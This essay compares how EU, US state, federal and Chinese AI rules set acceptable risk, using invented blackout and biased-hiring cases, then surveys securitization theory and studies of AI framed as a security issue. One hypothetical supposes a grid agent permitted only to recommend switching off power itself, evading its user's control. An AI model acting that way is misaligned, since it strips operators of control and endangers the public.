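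Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. The Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring programs, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted the duties to start at most six or 12 months after a decision that the standards were available, but the member states and the Parliament preferred fixed dates. Companies now know when they must comply, but if the standards are late again, they will have to judge acceptable risk without them. Until December 2027, the rejected women must rely mainly on Europe's older equality laws.

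### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind the network agent. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which is a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" that can spread at scale through the products built on it. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in *Recital 110*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

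The definition doesn't specify a number of casualties. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so a model could leave the category because other companies' models improved, without becoming less dangerous. To make the rule easier to apply, legislators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

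The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives providers one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

For each risk, the provider writes its own acceptance criteria. It defines measurable levels of risk, mainly by what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It explains why these levels are suitable and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

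The Code's approach is close to the capability thresholds that developers had already built for themselves. It adds outside pressure, because signatories must justify their criteria to the Commission's AI Office and can't leave out manipulation, whereas OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. But the Code sets no level of risk for judging whose criteria are wrong if one signatory might stop at a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, and another only at a model that can help an expert invent one.

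### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties in SB 315 start a year later.

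AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording.

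A large enough disaster isn't sufficient. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The blackout's $1.5 billion of damage is enough to meet the threshold. Its 40 deaths would be enough only if at least 11 other people were seriously injured. But the blackout doesn't meet the definition if the agent simply made a mistake while doing its job. A person who made that mistake might be charged with manslaughter, which isn't one of the listed crimes.

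Suppose the electricity company had only allowed the agent to make recommendations, but the agent found a way to switch off the power itself. It would have evaded its user's control, so the same blackout would now count as a catastrophe. The developer would also have to report it as a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Developers must report even a single death if loss of control over the model caused it.

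The two figures can give odd results. An incident that killed 50 people and did exactly $1 billion of damage would meet neither, while one that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the first. The type of loss also matters, so if $900 million of the blackout's cost had been lost trade, a court might have to decide whether that was a loss of property. New York's legislators settled one such question by excluding falls in share value.

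Legislators changed the casualty figure as they negotiated. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set it at more than 100 people. New York's law also used 100 deaths when Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the law or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise used much of California's wording and so lowered the figure to 50, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The lower figure made the law stricter, but the amendment also cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely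 with California* reports.

The hiring program is far outside all three laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk and not on more immediate problems such as bias or privacy. Other laws can still prohibit the discrimination. Illinois, for instance, changed its human rights law from January 2026 to cover employers whose use of AI has a discriminatory effect. American legislators have treated unfair hiring as a civil rights issue, under laws that don't mention frontier models.

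### A severity without a probability

The state laws define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but they set no limit on how likely it may be. Developers must publish a framework that describes their safeguards and the capability thresholds they have chosen. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

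A developer could apparently comply with SB 53 while following a published framework that accepts a 5% chance per year of killing a thousand people. Legislators are relying on developers being too embarrassed to publish such a figure, as they probably would be. But a developer that promised to keep the chance below one in a million and failed to do so could be fined, because all large developers must follow their own frameworks. This gives developers a reason to promise little and write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues had already found plenty of vague wording in 2025, before most of these laws existed.

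The states settled one argument about marginal risk by not counting dangerous information from a model if people can get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook with the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot.

Illinois adds a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, reports on whether the developer has complied with the law and on its internal controls. The auditor could find that a developer had ignored its own threshold, but wouldn't have to say whether the threshold was too high. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the audit's scope when it describes it as a safety audit of frontier models.

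### NIST and the White House accord

The American federal government has no comparable law. Its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. NIST explicitly declined to prescribe a risk tolerance, saying that the right level depends on context and use. It did recommend that an organisation stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already happening.

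NIST counts discrimination as a harm, so the framework applies to both invented cases. But it doesn't count discrimination as a safety failure, because it uses "safe" for systems that don't endanger life, health, property or the environment, and lists fairness as a separate quality of a trustworthy system. An employer that follows the framework should look for the gap between men and women and then decide for itself how large a gap to tolerate.

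On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. These steps determine who checks a company's work but don't set a level of risk to check it against, so the auditor will presumably use the company's own.

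### China's pass rates

Chinese regulators have gone furthest in setting numbers. In 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which applies to chatbots and similar services open to the public. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The committee listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including violent and obscene content and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

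| What the company tests, under the 2024 document | Required result |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 items of training data, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of the training data, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

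The last limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. Some of the questions the chatbot should answer are about China's political system and history, so it can't refuse all political questions.

Two testers who agree on which answers are acceptable should get the same pass rate from the same answers, so the pass rate is easier to check than anything in Article 9 or SB 53. It is still subject to sampling error, and a model with a true rate of 89% would pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six. But what the pass rate measures depends on the committee's list. A chatbot that accurately described an argument for independence might fail on some questions, and someone who didn't think such answers harmful could reject the result even if it was calculated correctly. The pass rate also gives every question equal weight, so an answer that could get a patient killed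 lowers it by the same amount as one that insults a region.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Rules | Blackout: 40 deaths, $1.5 billion | Hiring: 3,000 women lose interviews |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident from the first death | A harm to fundamental rights |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Catastrophic only if the model did one of the listed things | Not covered |
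| NIST framework | A harm, with no set tolerance | A harm, but not a safety harm, with no set tolerance |
| White House accord | No level of risk set | No level of risk set |
| China's standard | Probably not covered, since the agent isn't a public service | Probably not covered, for the same reason |

The EU and the American states disagree most about the hiring program. EU legislators focused on what people would use a system for, and choosing who gets a job was an obvious use to regulate. The state legislators focused on what the most powerful models might do that no earlier technology could, which leaves out unfair hiring because it existed long before AI. Better evidence about the program would not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups were asking different questions.

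The three laws differ on the blackout for another reason. The EU definition of a serious incident includes any death that an AI system causes, even indirectly, and serious harm to property. Under the state laws, whether the blackout counts depends on what the model did, so investigators would have to study the agent's records to find out whether it had made an error or evaded control. A court might also have to define "evading the control" of a user, because none of the three laws does.

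The deaths alone do not prove that the developer broke these laws in either place. A provider can reduce a risk to a level that everyone finds acceptable, and the harm can still happen. The EU authority would ask whether the provider had properly assessed and reduced the risk, and a state attorney general would ask whether the developer had followed its framework and reported the incident on time.

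### The case for leaving the level open

The strongest reason to leave the level of acceptable risk open is that Article 9 applies to uses as varied as hiring programs, exam marking and equipment in power stations, and no single number could suit them all. What society will tolerate also changes, and statutes can't easily be updated to match. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, and a figure that made sense for one year's models might be useless for the next year's.

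These arguments justify keeping some numbers out of legislation better than they justify leaving every number to the company. Legislators can ask officials to update a number. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year from 2027, to keep up with technology and international standards. But the review covers only which models and developers are subject to the law, not the definition of catastrophic risk.

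British safety law also leaves a lot to a company's judgement, but an inspector can tell the company that its judgement is wrong, and has published limits to refer to. European authorities will have a similar power over high-risk systems, but without published limits to refer to. In New York, the attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework, but not merely because the framework is reckless.

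Courts are the remaining check. After the blackout, bereaved families could sue the electricity company or the developer for negligence, and a judge or jury would decide whether it had taken reasonable care. New York's law gives families no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact. Lawsuits let someone other than the company set the standard, using the facts of a real accident. But in this case that would happen only after 40 people had died, and it couldn't happen at all if a disaster left no working courts.

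Legislators can also weaken this check. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly and met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. If a state passed a bill like this and also let developers set the acceptable level of risk, a careless developer with a published protocol might never have to defend the level it chose.

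## Security as a social construction in critical security studies

The American state laws treat equally deadly AI failures differently, and governments treat other dangers unevenly too. They have fought terrorism with armies and secret surveillance, but they deal with road accidents, which kill far more people, through speed limits and seat belts. Scholars in critical security studies, a branch of international relations, ask how some problems become matters of security while others don't. Most answer that people turn a problem into a security issue by what they say and do about it.

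In *European non traditional security theory*, Croft identifies three prominent bodies of theory. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed securitization theory, Ken Booth and Richard Wyn Jones developed a theory of emancipation, and Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans promoted a theory of "insecuritization". Scholars usually call these the Copenhagen, Welsh and Paris Schools, respectively.

### Wæver's objection to "more security"

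In the 1980s many writers wanted "security" to cover more than defence against foreign armies. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for example, built a definition on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, objected that almost anything can frustrate one of these needs, so "security" would become another name for everything good. The word would also keep its old associations with defence and the state. Calling pollution a security threat therefore invites the state to respond as it would to an enemy, which may be a poor way to reduce pollution.

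Wæver therefore kept the traditional meaning of security and used Clausewitz's theory of war to explain what was distinctive about it. In this theory, war decides whether a state survives as an independent unit, so every other question has to wait, and each side has reason to use all its forces. Wæver thought people could apply the same reasoning to economic, political or other problems by presenting them as a matter of whether the state is "to be or not to be". In his view, security issues are urgent, the state claims extraordinary powers to deal with them, and the threat could leave a community unable to decide anything else for itself.

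### The steps of securitization

Wæver argued that calling something a security issue is a speech act, meaning that saying it is an action as well as a description. In the same way, a person who says "I promise" in the right circumstances has made a promise. A government representative who calls something a security issue claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, securitization begins when a securitizing actor, usually somebody with authority, names an existential threat to a referent object, the thing that the actor says needs protection, such as a state or a nation. The actor argues that ordinary procedures are too slow or too weak and asks for exceptional measures. An audience, such as a parliament, a cabinet or the public, then accepts or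 rejects the claim. If it accepts, the government can legitimately take "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", such as detaining people without trial (the book is quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

Wæver and Buzan define securitization as a *successful* speech act, which, as Stritzel (2007) quotes them, constructs "an intersubjective understanding", meaning one that depends on what people accept together. A banknote's value is intersubjective in this sense, because it would disappear if everybody doubted it but doesn't change when one person does. An attempt to securitize an issue is, on its own, only a "securitizing move". If a minister calls a dock strike a threat to the nation's survival and parliament refuses her the powers she wants, she has made a securitizing move, but the strike is still an ordinary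 industrial dispute.

*Copenhagen school*, a set of lecture slides that draws on the 1998 book, lists three conditions that make success more likely. The speaker has to follow the "grammar" of security, which consists of an existential threat, a referent object and a demand for emergency measures. The speaker also needs authority over the audience. Features of the alleged threat can also help or hinder. For example, it is easier to persuade people that a neighbouring country is dangerous when its tanks are at the border. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thus allowed that facts can influence the outcome, although they did not make the truth of the claim a condition of success.

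The audience is the least clear part of the theory. In his 1995 essay, Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "by definition" when elites declare it to be one, which seems to leave nobody able to refuse. The later version gives the audience the power to refuse but doesn't specify who belongs to it. Paul Roe showed why this matters in a 2008 article on Britain's decision to invade Iraq. Different audiences can have different functions, and in 2003 Parliament authorised the war while much of the public opposed it. Whether an analyst judges the government's move a success could therefore depend on whether they look at Parliament or at the street protests.

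### Eastern Europe before and after 1989

Wæver's main example is communist Eastern Europe, where governments regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a possible danger. In the theory's terms, party leaders were the securitizing actors, unrest or foreign influence was the threat, and the communist order was the referent object. The audience that mattered most was the rest of the ruling elite. As long as its members accepted a leader's claim that the system was in danger, he could use force against protesters, if necessary with an ally's tanks. Wæver acknowledges that a government also needed police or soldiers who would obey.

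Some Western politicians tried to make these governments less inclined to claim an emergency. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". If a regime no longer feared for its borders, it would have less excuse for treating a visiting relative or a foreign newspaper as an attack. Wæver, whose slogan was "less security, more politics!", calls this desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary bargaining.

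In 1989 the regimes collapsed. They had lacked popular support for decades and their economies were doing badly, but Wæver thinks the new factor was that the elites had lost confidence in themselves. In earlier crises the party had removed its leader, and the new one had won back the elite by calling for order, but this time nobody wanted to take over. Wæver calls this a "speech act failure".

That phrase could describe a leader calling for order and being ignored, or no leader being willing to call for it. Only the first is a failed attempt. There is also a more material explanation, which is that Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue the regimes, giving their leaders good reason to keep quiet. Wæver admits that the collapse surprised analysts who thought as he did, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

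### Macrosecuritization

The Copenhagen School originally concentrated on what it called the middle level of world politics, where states and other political communities treat one another as friends or enemies and can easily present each other as threats. Speakers usually find it harder to persuade an audience to accept emergency measures to protect one individual or the whole world. Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, decided that the focus on the middle level had left out too much of what happens above it.

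Macrosecuritization is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as humanity or a civilisation. It follows the same steps as other securitization, but it can organise many smaller securitizations around one overarching threat. During the Cold War, Western leaders spoke of defending the free world against communism. A civil war in Africa or an election in Italy could then become part of that struggle, even if the people involved were mostly concerned with land or wages. Buzan and Wæver call the larger patterns that such linked issues form "security constellations".

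No parliament represents all of humanity, so each government decides for itself whether to accept a claim made on humanity's behalf, and may accept it for its own reasons. An introduction to the theory published by E-International Relations warns against describing terrorism as a "global" threat as if it concerned everyone equally, and recommends asking whose security is at stake, from what, and who is providing it. The warning is fair for terrorism, which is far more common in some countries than in others. It applies less to a large asteroid on course for Earth, which would endanger people whether or not they worried about it.

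### The Welsh School and emancipation

Booth, who taught at Aberystwyth in Wales, gave security a different purpose in *Security and Emancipation* (1991): emancipation, by which he meant freeing people from the constraints that stop them from doing what they would freely choose to do. These constraints include war, poverty, poor education and political oppression. In a dictatorship, a journalist who expects the police at her door is not secure, even if well-defended borders make the state secure.

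Wyn Jones connected this approach to the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers who wanted social theory to help people free themselves as well as describe their situation. Peoples and Vaughan Williams (2010), in *Critical Security Studies*, explain that supporters of the Welsh programme *deepen* security by tracing ideas about it to underlying beliefs about politics, *extend* it to more issues and to individual people, and *focus* it on emancipation. On this view, someone who thinks politics is mainly about states will tend to look for threats to states and may overlook the journalist.

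Booth thinks people need more security and Wæver usually wants less, partly because they use the word differently. Booth means a condition that people are in, while Wæver means a way of handling an issue that gives governments special powers. Booth could support better protection for the journalist without wanting anyone to declare an emergency.

Wæver and Booth disagree about whether an analyst can say what people need. Wæver writes that all attempts to define people's "objective interests" have failed, and that only elites, speaking through institutions, can put an issue on the security agenda. Booth's approach requires an analyst to judge who is insecure even if no official has mentioned them. This lets him criticise a government that ignores hunger, but he needs a defensible account of what people would freely choose. People can also want incompatible freedoms, for example when a landless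 family's escape from poverty depends on taking land from someone else's farm.

### The Paris School and routine work

Bigo and his colleagues study police officers, border guards, customs officials and intelligence services. They found that these people can make something a security issue without a speech or an emergency. For example, if officials connect an immigration database to a list of criminal suspects, a border guard who checks a migrant's visa also checks whether the migrant is a suspect. The guard now treats every migrant as a potential threat, although nobody has announced that migrants threaten the nation and no parliament has voted on it.

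Bigo drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how members of a profession compete for influence. Security professionals compete for budgets and authority, so each agency has reason to emphasise the dangers it knows how to handle. They also hold information that outsiders can't easily check, so politicians often have to rely on their word. Wæver saw a similar motive among strategic analysts after the Cold War. In late 1989 the journal *Survival*, which had a mainly military outlook, published a special issue on threats such as migration, drugs and environmental damage. He thought security establishments took up these subjects partly to stay relevant and keep their analysts employed.

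A threat can be real even if an organisation gains from public fear of it, as a fire brigade does from fear of fire. The focus on routine also makes it harder to say when an issue has not become a matter of security, because almost every government department keeps files on people and sorts them by risk. The Copenhagen version has a clearer test, which is whether anyone set aside the normal rules, but it would overlook the connected database.

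### The constructivist argument

Constructivists hold that important parts of political life exist because people jointly treat them as real. Members of the three schools emphasise different things, but much of their case for calling security a social construction can be set out in four premises:

1. Treating a problem as a security issue changes what governments do about it, often by giving them more power and less scrutiny.
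2. The amount of harm a problem can cause does not by itself determine whether people treat it in this way.
3. A problem becomes a security issue when people with enough authority describe it or handle it as one, and enough others go along with them.
4. Those people could have dealt with the same problem differently.

Human decisions and habits therefore determine whether an issue counts as a security matter, so it makes sense to ask the people responsible to justify its classification.

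Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde offered figures that suggest the amount of harm something causes does not determine whether it is treated as a security issue. Traffic accidents killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. Terrorist attacks killed an average of 5,312 people a year worldwide from 1994 to 2004. People nevertheless accepted road deaths as a matter for ordinary regulation, while security officials treated terrorism as a top priority.

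These figures show that past deaths don't determine whether something is treated as a security issue, but other facts might still explain the difference. Terrorists adapt to precautions, and one successful attack may encourage more. The worst possible attack is also much worse than the worst car crash, and some counterterrorism spending may have kept deaths down. *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*, published by E-International Relations, quotes Thierry Balzacq and Stefano Guzzini's suitably cautious claim that the existence and management of some issues as security problems "does not necessarily depend upon objective, or purely material conditions". This allows material conditions to matter a great deal in many cases.

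### The modest claim and the strong claim

The argument supports the modest claim that treating something as a security issue is a social act. Some critics, and occasionally supporters, take constructivists to be making the much stronger claim that no threat exists apart from such acts.

If a village lies below a cracked dam, its council could send an engineer, publish a repair schedule, or declare an emergency and evacuate everyone. The modest claim, that the crack does not determine which of these the council chooses, is plainly true. The villagers would drown if the dam burst, even if nobody had ever described it as dangerous, so the strong claim is wrong to imply that they would be under no threat.

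A constructivist needs another premise to get from the modest claim to the strong one. One candidate is that people encounter dangers only through language, so nothing meaningful remains without language. The first half is doubtful, since someone can feel an earthquake without having a word for it. Even if it were true, the second half wouldn't follow. People need words to discuss bacteria, but bacteria infected people long before anyone had a word for them.

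Wæver is best read as claiming that *security status* exists only because people confer it, which is consistent with armies and floods being able to kill people regardless of their status. Some of his wording suggests the strong claim, as when he writes that the word "security" is itself the act and that the utterance is "the primary reality". But in the same essay he says that a country needs adequate military strength if a foreign army crosses its border, and that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintentional.

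David Campbell comes closer to the strong claim in *Writing Security* (1992), where he denies that danger is an objective condition. He accepts that diseases, accidents and political violence kill people, but argues that events become "dangers" only when somebody interprets them as dangerous, and that governments interpret some this way and ignore others. Few if any prominent scholars in the field appear to hold the strong claim literally.

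Others go further than Wæver about the referent object, the thing under threat. Behnke, in *Postmodernising Security*, criticises him and other constructivists for taking the existence of states for granted, and argues that security also helps to make the state. Border controls, for example, protect a country, but they also help create the difference between citizens and foreigners on which it depends. This is a strong claim about the referent object, but someone can accept it and still believe that an invading army is physically real.

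### McSweeney on identity and evidence

Bill McSweeney attacked the Copenhagen School, and helped to popularise its name, in a review of several books by its members. One of the books, from 1993, treated societies as referent objects (things to be secured) separate from states. It held that a society depends on its identity to survive, as a state depends on its sovereignty.

McSweeney (1996), in *Identity and security*, objected that the Copenhagen school treated identity as a fact when it is a process. Being Irish or Danish results from negotiation among people and interest groups, some of whom have much more power than others. He thought the conflicts in Northern Ireland and the former Yugoslavia might have produced the separate identities that analysts assumed had caused them. His complaint was partly that the school was not constructivist enough.

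McSweeney also asked who may speak for a society. According to the 1993 book, analysts can tell in hindsight, once society has backed a speaker. He replied that this doesn't help, because analysts would first have to know what counts as "society" backing someone. He imagined the French far-right politician Jean-Marie Le Pen winning a majority over to a racist idea of France. A poll could confirm that Le Pen had succeeded, but it couldn't show whether anyone ought to accept or protect that idea.

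McSweeney thought that claims about threats, unlike claims about identity, could be checked against facts outside the mind of the person making them. "Paranoia, or complacency, can be challenged by evidence," he wrote. If analysts gave up this check, he argued, they would hand security policy to "demagogues and paranoiacs". In the Le Pen case, crime statistics could refute a false claim that immigrants cause most burglaries, but no statistic could determine whether French identity should include immigrants. He concluded that disputes over identity need a moral judgement informed by the facts, and that it is better to make that judgement openly.

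Buzan and Wæver replied in 1997 that people construct identities, but that these can become stable enough for an analyst to treat them as given for a while. This is reasonable for a study of a single election or war, but riskier for one of a country where identities are changing quickly. *Societal Security*, a paper on the Kurds, offers a way to combine the two positions. It examines how rival groups within Kurdish society identified threats as part of an effort to reshape Kurdish identity, so it can use the Copenhagen concept without assuming that all Kurds share a fixed identity. *Societal security and social psychology* nevertheless repeats the complaint that the Copenhagen School treats societies as independent agents, and adds that the school's definition of identity is too vague.

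### People who cannot speak

Lene Hansen argued in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000) that a theory of security based on public claims has difficulty with people who can't safely speak. She discussed women in Pakistan at risk of "honour" killing. A woman who reported a rape could face a charge of adultery, and her complaint might provoke the relatives she feared, so silence could be her safest option. An analyst who studied only public claims about security would find none from her and might conclude that there was no security problem.

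Hansen also pointed out that the Copenhagen School looks for large groups with a shared identity, such as nations or religious communities. Women are divided among these groups, so an analysis of threats to the nation can miss threats to them as women. She wanted researchers to study images and bodily acts as well as speech.

McDonald argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the securitization framework is too narrow because it concentrates on the speech of dominant actors, the moment when they intervene, and the naming of threats. A community's idea of security may also include things it values and hopes to keep, and may have developed over decades before any political leader gave a speech about it.

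Defenders can answer that securitization theory is meant to explain how issues gain political status, which includes explaining why honour killings are absent from a government's agenda. A researcher could study who kept them off it. But she must already know that the women are in danger, and she can't learn this from the government's speeches. She needs hospital records, police files or confidential interviews. Hansen's example is therefore awkward for anyone who accepts the strong claim, because the women are in the most danger where nobody can speak about it.

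### Threats that exist whatever anyone says

Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that some threats are "brute", meaning they can harm people or destroy a community however anyone describes them. He distinguished these from threats that depend on institutions and language. He also argued that a speaker's success in persuading an audience that something is a threat depends on the audience's feelings and interests, the speaker's power and the wider situation, as well as the words used. For example, a warning about invasion will be more persuasive just after a neighbouring country has mobilised its army.

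Balzacq did not think a real threat was necessary for success. A government can persuade people of an invented danger or fail to persuade them of a real one. Whether a threat exists and whether people accept it as a security issue are therefore separate questions that need separate evidence. For example, an engineer can examine a dam for cracks, and a political scientist can study whether the council believed the engineer's warning.

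Vuori defends a reading closer to Wæver's, which distinguishes what people do *in* saying something from what they bring about *by* saying it. Someone who shouts "Fire!" gives a warning, whether or not anyone runs. Vuori takes the political context seriously, but wants to study how speaking can itself change that context, for instance by committing a government to respond. He thinks this approach also keeps attention on the speaker's responsibility. If an analyst explained every securitization by the audience's mood and the balance of power, a minister who asked for emergency powers might seem to have had little choice.

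This defence is compatible with Balzacq's point about brute threats. The minister is responsible for what she said, and whether there was really a fire is a separate question.

### When securitization is justified

Wæver usually regards securitization as a bad sign, because it helps elites take powers and avoid debate. He opposed calling environmental damage a security issue partly for this reason. He also thought environmental damage fit poorly with the logic of war, because security had traditionally involved one side imposing its will on another, and polluters are not trying to conquer the people they harm.

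Others think the security label can be useful. Anatol Lieven argued in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020) that calling climate change a security threat could produce a response on the scale the problem requires, partly because conservatives tend to respect military officers who warn about the climate. He accepted that governments can overreact to problems they have securitized, as in the war on terror. He and Wæver disagree largely about the consequences of securitizing a problem, which may differ from one problem to another.

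Rita Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory to judge particular cases of securitization. Her first requirement is an objective existential threat, so a government that invents a plot can't justify its emergency powers by persuading the public. The referent object must also deserve protection because it serves basic human needs. Those who securitize must sincerely intend to protect it, expect to do more good than harm, and have a reasonable chance of success compared with the alternatives.

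For Floyd, a real threat isn't enough to justify force. In 1989, the leader of a communist government could truthfully have said that protesters threatened the regime's survival. But by her standard he would also have had to show that the regime met its citizens' basic needs well enough to deserve saving, and that shooting protesters would do more good than harm.

Floyd's first requirement is harder to apply in advance. An official may have to decide about the cracked dam with only an estimate of the probability that it will burst. Floyd requires a sufficiently high probability of existential harm, and the engineer's estimate doesn't determine what is sufficient. A Copenhagen scholar would point out that an expert who publicly declares the threat real is also making a securitizing move, but this doesn't make her measurements of the crack any less accurate.

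## AI treated as a security issue

People describe AI as a danger to their country or to humanity as a whole. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2019 a commission advising Congress wrote about AI largely as a contest with China. In the Copenhagen School's terms, both were securitizing moves, which succeed only if an audience accepts them. The moves are easier to study than the audience's acceptance because speakers leave texts behind.

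### Threat and risk in American documents

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) collected 25 American texts, dated 2024 or earlier, from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which codes appeared together.

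Researchers have found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Speakers who use the language of threat name an enemy, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. Those who use the language of risk describe conditions that could lead to harm, and ask for precautions and monitoring. For example, one official might warn that China will overtake America unless Congress acts this year, while another might ask developers to look for flaws that could cause a blackout.

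"Regulation" accounted for 20.3% of the codes applied to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and "militarization" for 1.6%. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the shares were 3.3% and 10.7%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from the institutions' roles, since defence bodies look for enemies and civilian departments manage risks. They left open whether party politics also matters. Most of the texts focused on threats date from Donald Trump's first term and most of those focused on risks from Biden's, but a 2020 order by Trump on the government's own use of AI leaned towards risk.

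Most of the technical experts treated humanity as what needed protection. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, warned of catastrophe but asked for ordinary tools such as research and international rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as threat language that goes beyond normal risk management. This reads a lot into one sentence, in which the Center calls for "a global priority" but doesn't propose any measure.

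The study covers only government documents that already discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so it can't show how often officials talk about AI in this way. One source, a commission with "national security" in its name, was likely to mention armies in any case. The study also counts what speakers asked for without measuring whether anyone agreed.

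### One word in three jurisdictions

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, covering 2023 to 2025. A program moved a 15-word window along each text, recorded which words appeared in it together, and scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two words appear together about as often as expected by chance.

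| Texts | Word most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows with that word | Windows with both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | *wěndìng* (stability) | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. In their reading, European officials certify products that must not hurt people, American officials want systems that perform reliably, and Chinese officials want to keep society stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments alone can't align the three sets of rules.

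The European result is based on plenty of text, but the American one isn't. A word that occurs once falls inside 15 successive windows, so "robustness" probably occurs only once in the American texts in the form that the program counted. It scores highly because that one mention happens to be close to "safety", which occurs only 26 times. "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety", about ten times as many as "robustness" does, but scores lower because it is also common elsewhere. A reader who went by the number of shared windows instead would conclude that American officials connect safety with harm, much as engineers do.

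In the Chinese result, some of the ties between *ānquán* and stability may come from passages that have little to do with safety, because the word also means security. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that officials may not enforce rules as written. They assume that all three governments have securitized AI. Their European evidence doesn't fit this assumption well, because certifying products before sale is ordinary market regulation.

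### National security and the survival of humanity

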